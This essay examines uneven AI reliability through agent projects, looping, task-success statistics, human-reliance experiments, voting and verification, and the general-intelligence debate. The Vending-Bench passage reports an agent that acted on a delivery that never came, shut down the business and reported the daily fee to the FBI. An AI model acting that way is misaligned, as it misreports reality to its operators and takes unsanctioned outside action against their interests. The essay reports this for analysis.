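The largest project is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model completed a version of the proof in Lean. A mathematician who was still working on his own version congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The model's version took 11 days with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

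The work was split into 60,475 files, half of them no longer than 63 lines (Ullrich, 2026). Ullrich thinks this is because the software that organised the work gave each significant theorem its own file and kept statements separate from proofs. An agent could therefore use a theorem without reading its proof.

| Project | Lines | Time | What checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million | About a week | A judge agent after each cycle |
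| Anthropic's compiler | 100,000 | Two weeks | Test suites and GCC |
| Rašić's browser | 400,000, plus tests | Seven weeks | Tests and comparison with Chromium |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Lean |

Three of these projects had an outside standard of correctness from the start, which filters out failed attempts as Lean does for proofs. Rašić's agent, for example, runs small tests in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, and copies the resulting behaviour. All 2,745 elements on the BBC's page are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Willison had predicted that existing tests would be the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI.

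Carlini warns that agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. He also had to make the tests easier for a model to use. They printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and put the word "ERROR" and the reason on the same line so that an agent could search for it. Agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but different agents ran different samples so that together they covered all the tests.

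Simple mistakes can survive in advanced work that isn't fully checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mathematicians make sign errors too, but the proof checker Lean would have rejected the step.

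### What a line count measures

A large line count shows that a system kept working for a long time without the project collapsing, which models couldn't do a few years ago. It is weak evidence that the model understood the program. Carlini notes that code written by language models often duplicates existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates, which improved the compiler by making it shorter.

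Line counts also depend on the type of work. In another Cursor project, agents moved the company's own product to a different framework, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000, a net gain of 73,000. Cursor's agents had also written 1.6 million lines for an Excel clone, more than for the browser, and the clone was still unfinished.

The Fermat proof has about 100,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original. This ratio reflects the detail Lean requires and this model's way of writing more than the difficulty of the mathematics. Lean checks that the final theorem follows, but not that the steps match the published proof. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) found that some intermediate results are narrower than those in the cited papers or use different definitions. None of the differences revealed a mathematical error.

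How a program behaves is a better measure of a model's coding ability than how long the program is. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark O'Connell (2026) presents for the research institute Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. A model can't do well on this benchmark just by writing more code.

A program that works is only partial evidence that the agent understands it, because the agent may have made many changes and kept those that passed, without a clear idea of why the others failed. Fixing one fault without breaking anything else is a harder test of whether the agent knows how the parts fit together, and Opus 4.6 reached its limit on such fixes.

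### Two bugs in turn

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever described a small version of the same problem. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. The two bugs can alternate from then on, which makes b exactly 1 in the earlier arithmetic.

Besides the explanation that companies train models on tasks resembling their tests, Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded". A simpler contributing cause is that each message from the user names only one bug, and nothing checks for the other. Testing for both bugs after every change would reveal the cycle on its second turn. This wouldn't guarantee a correct fix, but the model would have to look for a change that fixes both bugs.

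Sutskever didn't name a model or give a log, so nobody can rerun the example or tell how common it was.

Models have also gotten stuck in loops while playing computer games. In early 2025, Anthropic broadcast Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, and the model spent days trying to get out of one cave. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes similar trouble in Pokémon Blue. Once the history had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. A false statement in its goals or summary could also make it pursue an impossible goal for a very long time.

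Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless finished the game, in about 813 hours on its first run and 406 on a second run with an improved surrounding program. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 with roughly a third of the actions o3 needed. Later models therefore get out of the cave, though they may still have gone in circles before finishing.

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, shows the same unevenness in a simulated business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and has to keep a vending machine stocked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But in its worst run the model sold nothing. In one run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued,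 it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

The breakdowns weren't clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so lost information is unlikely to be the main cause. A false belief that the agent never corrected better explains this example. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a revised version of the test. Complete breakdowns must have become much rarer for the average to rise so far, although the two versions aren't directly comparable.

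Yet in *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of Cursor's command-line tool reports that the same model, Opus 4.6, filled about 1,000 tokens of its reasoning with the word "are". A respondent calls this a known issue that had previously affected DeepSeek and Codex models, and advises the user to stop the request and run it again, which is easy when somebody is watching. Developers using Gemini 3 have also reported loops.

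Without published loop rates for the newest models, it is hard to tell whether they still loop. But GPT-5.5 needlessly rechecked an answer it had already written down, which shows that unproductive repetition continued well into 2026.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI has published rates for its own staff's use of agents, which are more informative than single stories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would need:

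| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fell less with task length than a constant error rate would predict. Three-hour tasks succeeded 46 percent of the time. If a six-hour task were like two of them in a row, it would succeed 21 percent of the time (0.46²), but the observed rate was 35 percent. Agents may catch some of their errors along the way, or researchers may hand over long tasks only when they look suitable.

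Part of the rise over time could also come from people learning what agents are good at. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. This doesn't fit the idea that models do best where a program can check the result, since code is easier to test than a judgment about a training run. Agents may have done worse on serving code because it has to be fast as well as correct, and speed was also a weakness of the compiler. This can't be confirmed without knowing how hard the tasks were.

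When an agent doesn't finish a task alone, one short correction from a researcher might be enough to save the work. In September, Fortune (2026) reported, using earlier OpenAI data, that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents had spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figures don't include the reasons for those interventions, so we can't tell how many failures began with a loop or a missed inference.

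OpenAI's other measures are even weaker evidence of quality. Its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. An agent stuck in a loop adds to both figures. The Rundown AI reports that in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

### What companies and users leave out

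Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they report on, and Cursor sells a tool that uses them. Carlini is unusually open about the compiler's faults and the earlier Claude models that couldn't build a useful one. But a company has little reason to describe a project it abandoned after a week, so we can't infer from the published successes what share of such projects succeed.

Outside reviews have limits too. When the research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also wasn't a controlled experiment, according to The Rundown AI.

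Users' reports have the opposite bias, because people rarely post about a model that worked normally. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 gets stuck in a loop. About 100 requests a day would loop, enough to fill a forum with complaints. The same number of complaints could come from a smaller service with a much higher rate, or from a common fault that most people don't report. The user who saw Opus 4.6 repeat "are" couldn't say how to reproduce it.

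The companies that run these services could count loops in their own logs. The only request in the reply to that user was to report back if the looping kept happening often.

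## Studies of whether people can foresee the failures

Users can protect themselves from a model's mistakes more easily if they know where to expect them. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong, and a user has time to check the 20 that look hardest. If all 10 errors are among those 20, the user can catch every one. If the errors are spread evenly across easy and hard tasks, the user will check only two and miss the other eight, even though the error rate is the same.

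People usually assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one of the same kind. This assumption works well for other people, but it can make a more capable model worse to rely on. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two hypothetical models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

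### What the early studies found

The 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which introduced the term "jagged frontier", gave 758 consultants either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the main results. On product development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 percent of those who also had the introduction.

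GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the hints, and many consultants followed its answer. One case can show how experts respond to a bad answer, but not how often they would get one. Because the case was hard, it also doesn't show whether they would have overlooked a simple mistake.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list. They rated each question's difficulty by the share of people expected to fail it. Models did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty is a useful guide to where models will fail. But in most of these areas, models made errors on even the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

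The team also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. People reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are easy to check. Newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead.

Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models with tools. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that models, regardless of size, still attempted number puzzles beyond their ability instead of declining. Recent Claude models reject most impossible engineering problems, but recognising that a problem has no solution is different from recognising that it is too hard for the model. Progress on one may therefore not carry over to the other.

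Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements and trained a small language model to predict the revisions. They then scored how well people's expectations would match eight models' actual answers. If b is the person's estimate that the model will be right, each question contributes:

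- b, if the model is right
- α × (1 − b), if the model is wrong

A larger α represents a more cautious user. For example, α is 99 for someone who uses a model only when at least 99 percent sure of it. The team then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1.

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when the required confidence was 50 percent (0.569) and the worst when it was 99 percent (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence. However, the scores at 99 percent ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The low scores of all eight models are more informative, because at 99 percent the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People would therefore have given each model about a 60 percent chance of correctly answering questions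 it went on to fail.

### How people respond to hard successes and easy failures

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people, but it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. In the experiment, 911 participants predicted whether it would solve one problem, saw its result on another, and predicted again. They expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. Their expectations rose more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

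In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78 percent of the time on easy problems and 23 percent on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15 percent when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

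Giving every problem to the AI was a fairly small mistake here. Over ten problems of each type, the best policy averages 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people. Rejecting a model because of a silly error can therefore lose more correct answers than trusting it too much, although this depends on the tasks.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence that failures on easy tasks discourage people from using a tool. In the experiment, 577 adults saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams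 and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The easiest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the hardest had seven boxes and a fork. Errors on the easy ones may not have seemed absurd enough to matter. Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people will accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Everyone knows what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person.

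Learning where a system fails is harder when it does many things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Participants carried their opinion of it from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task thinking the assistant 90 percent accurate would start the next with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who ended at 60 percent. Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial, which users of a real chatbot often don't.

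Most of these experiments used old models or errors that researchers had planted, so they are better evidence about people than about current models. Nobody appears to have published a study in which people predict the answers of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Rare errors may be harder to anticipate because users have fewer to learn from. At Astra's error rate of 2.2 percent on Humanity's First Exam, a user who asked 50 questions would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes.

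Asking a model to explain itself may not help people much in predicting its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

### Whether people notice a wrong answer

A user who can't foresee a mistake might still notice it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give a right or wrong answer.

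PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone got about 46 percent right. With a chatbot, they got 71 percent right when it was correct and 31 percent when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, those who opened the chat followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

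This doesn't mean that using the chatbot was foolish. If it is right with probability q, a user's expected accuracy is:

71q + 31(1 − q) = 31 + 40q

This exceeds 46 percent when q is above 0.375, so a chatbot that solved even half of such puzzles would raise people's average score. The loss comes from puzzles that some users would have solved alone.

Paying people to be accurate helps a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Accuracy was 27 percent without AI and 9 percent with it, rising to 16 percent when people using AI were paid to be accurate.

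People also ask models very easy questions more often than they expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody predicted they would use AI to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21 percent did.

### What a majority vote can repair

One remedy that doesn't depend on the user's judgement is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, the attempts are independent and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that a majority of five is right is:

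10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| One attempt | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that with enough attempts, voting settles on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another.

An average score therefore can't show whether voting will help. Suppose a model scores 70 percent because it always gets half the questions right and has a 40 percent chance on each of the rest. Voting would lower its score to 66 percent. If it instead always solved 70 percent of the questions and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the others, voting would change nothing.

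Both patterns occur in practice. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions, and voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of them for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual people would vote, and gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of those people. Voting also couldn't have helped the models that were wrong in all ten runs of the car wash question. Voting worked in the million-move Tower of Hanoi because single moves were usually right. The top models on Humanity's First Exam solved every family of questions at least once, so voting might correct many of their errors too.

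Attempts by one model are rarely independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

Reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On one mathematics test, when the smaller model got the same problem wrong twice, its two answers matched 51 percent of the time with reasoning and 38 percent without. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, which left fewer problems for a vote to decide. On the same test, voting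 among eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, with or without reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors are less consistent when reasoning is longer. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding and Althoubi's can both be true, because Hägele's team compared long chains of thought with shorter ones, while Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning.

Asking different models is only a partial solution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Shared errors may not fully explain the gap, because the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that the errors one model repeats often differ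 from another model's, so a second model can still help flag possible errors even if it shouldn't decide the answer.

### Checks by tests, tools and people

A test or a tool can reject an answer that the model gives every time, because it doesn't rely on the model's own opinion. These are the checks likely to catch five simple failures:

| Failure | Majority vote | Test or tool | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
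| Slip in a long sum | Yes, if the slips vary | Yes, a calculator | Only by redoing the sum |
| Miscounted letters | Only if the right count is most common | Yes, a short program | Yes, by looking at the word |
| Miscounted mugs in a picture | Only if the right count is most common | Sometimes, by enlarging the picture | Yes, by looking at the picture |
| Walking to the car wash | Only if "drive" is most common | Only if someone specifies that the car must be there | Usually |
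| Agent repeating a tool call | Unlikely | Yes, if the repeat is exact | Yes, if somebody is watching |

The car wash problem is the hardest case for automatic checking. A program could easily test whether a plan brings the car to the car wash, but whoever wrote that test would already have made the inference the model missed. Tests work best when someone can write down what counts as correct before seeing the answer, as when checking whether code compiles or a proof is valid.

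Loops are easier to detect because a program can spot an exact repeat without knowing the right answer. But stopping a repeat doesn't supply a better action, and blocking repeated calls did little to raise the success rate in CodeGym. Rules of this kind may be more useful in training. *HybridResearcher* (2026) trained an agent to answer research questions and ended training runs that broke rules against redundant or invalid calls. In later tests, the agent's frequency of repeated calls was 11 percent, compared with 49 percent for a version trained without the rules, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

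Some failures need no check because the user can see that the answer is missing. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished but failed to finish at least one run. A user could try those runs again, but might not notice that a fluent recommendation to walk to the car wash is wrong.

People can catch many simple mistakes in seconds, but only if they reread the question rather than judge how convincing the answer sounds. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. People may also make the same mistake as the model. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, both people and models often failed to say that soup on a table gets colder, although they recognized that soup on a stove gets warmer. A reviewer who works out an answer before reading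 the model's isn't influenced by it, but could still make the same mistake.

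## Whether these failures count against general intelligence

Many people take wrong answers about coffee mugs and car washes as proof that language models aren't generally intelligent. Written out in full, the argument is:

- General intelligence includes the competence that easy, everyday tasks require.
- Language models fail some easy, everyday tasks.
- A system that fails a task lacks the competence the task requires.
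- Therefore, language models don't have general intelligence.

The argument that these failures count against general intelligence assumes that a system that fails a task lacks the competence the task requires, though people rarely state this assumption. Taken literally, it would count against people too, since only 71.5 percent of them answered "drive" to the car wash question. Critics of the models need a weaker assumption, such as that a system lacks a competence if it fails much more often than people do, or in ways that a competent person wouldn't.

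People who think models already have general intelligence argue that it doesn't require reliable success on every easy task. Some cognitive scientists doubt that failing a task shows that a model lacks the underlying ability. How often models fail easy tasks also changes with each new release.

### Why critics think the mistakes matter

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the Apple puzzles in a June 2025 essay, *A knockout blow for LLMs?* He conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. A system could match people in every respect and still not meet this standard. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) tentatively called that model impressive. He wrote that the key question is how robust its abilities are, and that he expects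 many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more concerned with the kind of mistakes models make. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she writes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another. She concludes that if models have an internal picture of the world, it isn't like ours. This doesn't imply that they lack general intelligence, since an intelligence could be general and still differ from ours.

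Mitchell also explains why a high test score can mislead. The questions may have been in the training data, or the system may have relied on an irrelevant clue. One neural network, for example, was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Tests written for people also assume that the person taking them hasn't memorised large parts of the internet, so passing the bar exam may not mean the same for a model as for a lawyer. The same reasoning limits what we can infer from failures. A model that fails a children's riddle may not lack the abilities that a child who failed it would lack.

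Marina Mancoridis and colleagues made a related argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a few questions that only someone who understands it would answer correctly. If models misunderstand the concept in other ways, they could pass the same exam without understanding it. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

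One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 percent of the time when they had to write or edit an example of it. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

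People can also define things they can't produce, such as a good sonnet, so a correct definition followed by a bad example doesn't always show a lack of understanding. The failure to rhyme is more surprising because the task is so easy. But GPT-4o's last answer shows that it could recognise the mistake, which suggests that it had the relevant ability but didn't use it when choosing the word.

### Learning unfamiliar games

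In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks and defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a proof is weak evidence of intelligence if the model has practised on many similar proofs. A wrong answer about a car wash isn't strong evidence against intelligence either, unless it shows that the model has trouble learning.

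Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which in March 2026 released a test of this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and doesn't know the goal. The player must learn the rules by trying things and seeing what changes. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

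A player who finishes a level gets a score for efficiency:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the player took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

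To set the baseline, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games in this sense. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. A person who matched the baseline on three of five levels and then gave up would score 40 percent. The average person would therefore probably score well below 100 percent.

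When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5 percent. These are results from later in the year:

| Model | Standard setup | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The best scores come from ARC Prize's results page, and the newest scores for the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In a second setup, the developer's own software keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses it when it gets long. With that software, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison between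 Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two setups.

In March, *ARC-AGI-3* cited models' limited ability to deal with new domains as a key reason they fall short of AGI. Six months later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The organisation had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI. The claim that models can't efficiently learn an unfamiliar game has therefore lost its main evidence.

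Critics could still argue that the games were familiar to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of similar tasks and train on them. It also reports that Gemini 3 used the colour codes from an earlier ARC test, even though its prompt mentioned neither the test nor the codes. Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to check whether it included these games or similar ones.

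Efficiency also depends on which resource we count. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Measured in money, people are still much more efficient, though the price of using a model tends to fall quickly.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real problems. Faisal says the next version of the test, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas.

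GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on these games but made mistakes on Humanity's First Exam. Evidently, a model can learn new rules efficiently and still be unreliable on easy questions, so someone who accepts Chollet's definition has little reason to treat those mistakes as decisive evidence against general intelligence.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They don't require perfection, since we consider people generally intelligent even though they make mistakes.

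Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence for general intelligence, which Johnson describes in a summary for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that leading models had met the first two. Since then, a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the third level no longer looks far off.

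An older Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Modern computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general because people could program it for many kinds of calculation. The comparison helps separate the range of tasks a system can do from how often it does them correctly. However, ENIAC's breakdowns mostly came from failed parts and could interrupt any calculation, whereas models' errors cluster on particular questions, and some of those clusters might be gaps in what the models can do.

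The second level of evidence also has a weakness, because a model's success on hard problems is a poor guide to its success on easy ones. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly plan a trip to a car wash, but a model's olympiad results can't establish competent practical reasoning, which has to be tested separately. On the presence questions in CORE-100, some leading models were right every time and GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time, so the verdict for 2026 may depend on the model.

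*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". General intelligence comes in degrees, while many people use "AGI" for a threshold, so a model could have a good deal of general intelligence and still fall short of someone's threshold for AGI.

### Performance and competence

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky popularized this distinction in linguistics in the 1960s. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In a 2020 paper, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's failure may come from a constraint on its performance, and that a fair comparison should place similar constraints on both.

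People also make mistakes about things they know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Many people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Nobody concludes that they don't know the story. Their mistake closely resembles a model's error on an altered riddle.

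GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of a constraint on performance. The Decoder reports that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in one game no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Its original score was therefore poor evidence about whether it could work out the games' rules.

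But with enough help, almost any failure can look like a problem of performance. *ARC-AGI-3* describes software from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 percent but left its score on another at 0. The software's designers developed it using a few of the public games, so some of the competence behind the high score was theirs. Success with help is better evidence of a model's own competence if the help doesn't supply the missing idea. Jo's reasoning template meets this standard fairly well because it doesn't mention cars, but Jo's follow-up question about how the car would get washed does not meet it.

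### Lapses and missing abilities

A failure is probably a lapse if the model answers the same question correctly on other attempts more often than guessing would explain. One success isn't enough, because a model that guesses between two answers has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries.

Most of the leading models' errors on Humanity's First Exam look like lapses. The top five scored 100 percent on family pass@4, and many of the questions, such as the one about the colours of letters in a neon sign, would be hard to guess correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors on the car wash question also look like lapses, since Jo's template corrected most of them. An agent's repeated calls look like lapses too when the earlier result is still in its context window.

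Other failures look more like a missing ability. Models misjudged depth in pictures about as often when they could enlarge the image as when they couldn't. The small model trained to multiply without written steps never learned the middle digits of the answer, although its design allowed a solution. An agent that repeats a call because a summary left out the result is a different case, because it lacks information.

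The car wash question is harder to classify than these results suggest. Sonnet 4.5 knew that washing a car requires the car, so if the ability being tested is knowing such facts, the model had it and failed to use it. But everyday competence also includes noticing which facts matter when nobody points them out, and a model that misses unstated requirements more than half the time lacks at least part of that ability. Critics and defenders can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model lacks an ability.

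Comparing models with people can narrow this disagreement. On altered riddles, models without their reasoning modes looked for a nonexistent trick about four times as often as people did. Human mistakes show that occasional errors are compatible with general intelligence, but they don't show that such frequent errors are.

### How the definition decides the verdict

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the score, including reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

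By this definition, GPT-5 isn't AGI, but its lack of one kind of memory counts against it far more than an occasional silly answer does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't say whether prompted performance is enough, so it's unclear how to score a model that gets the car wash question right only with a template.

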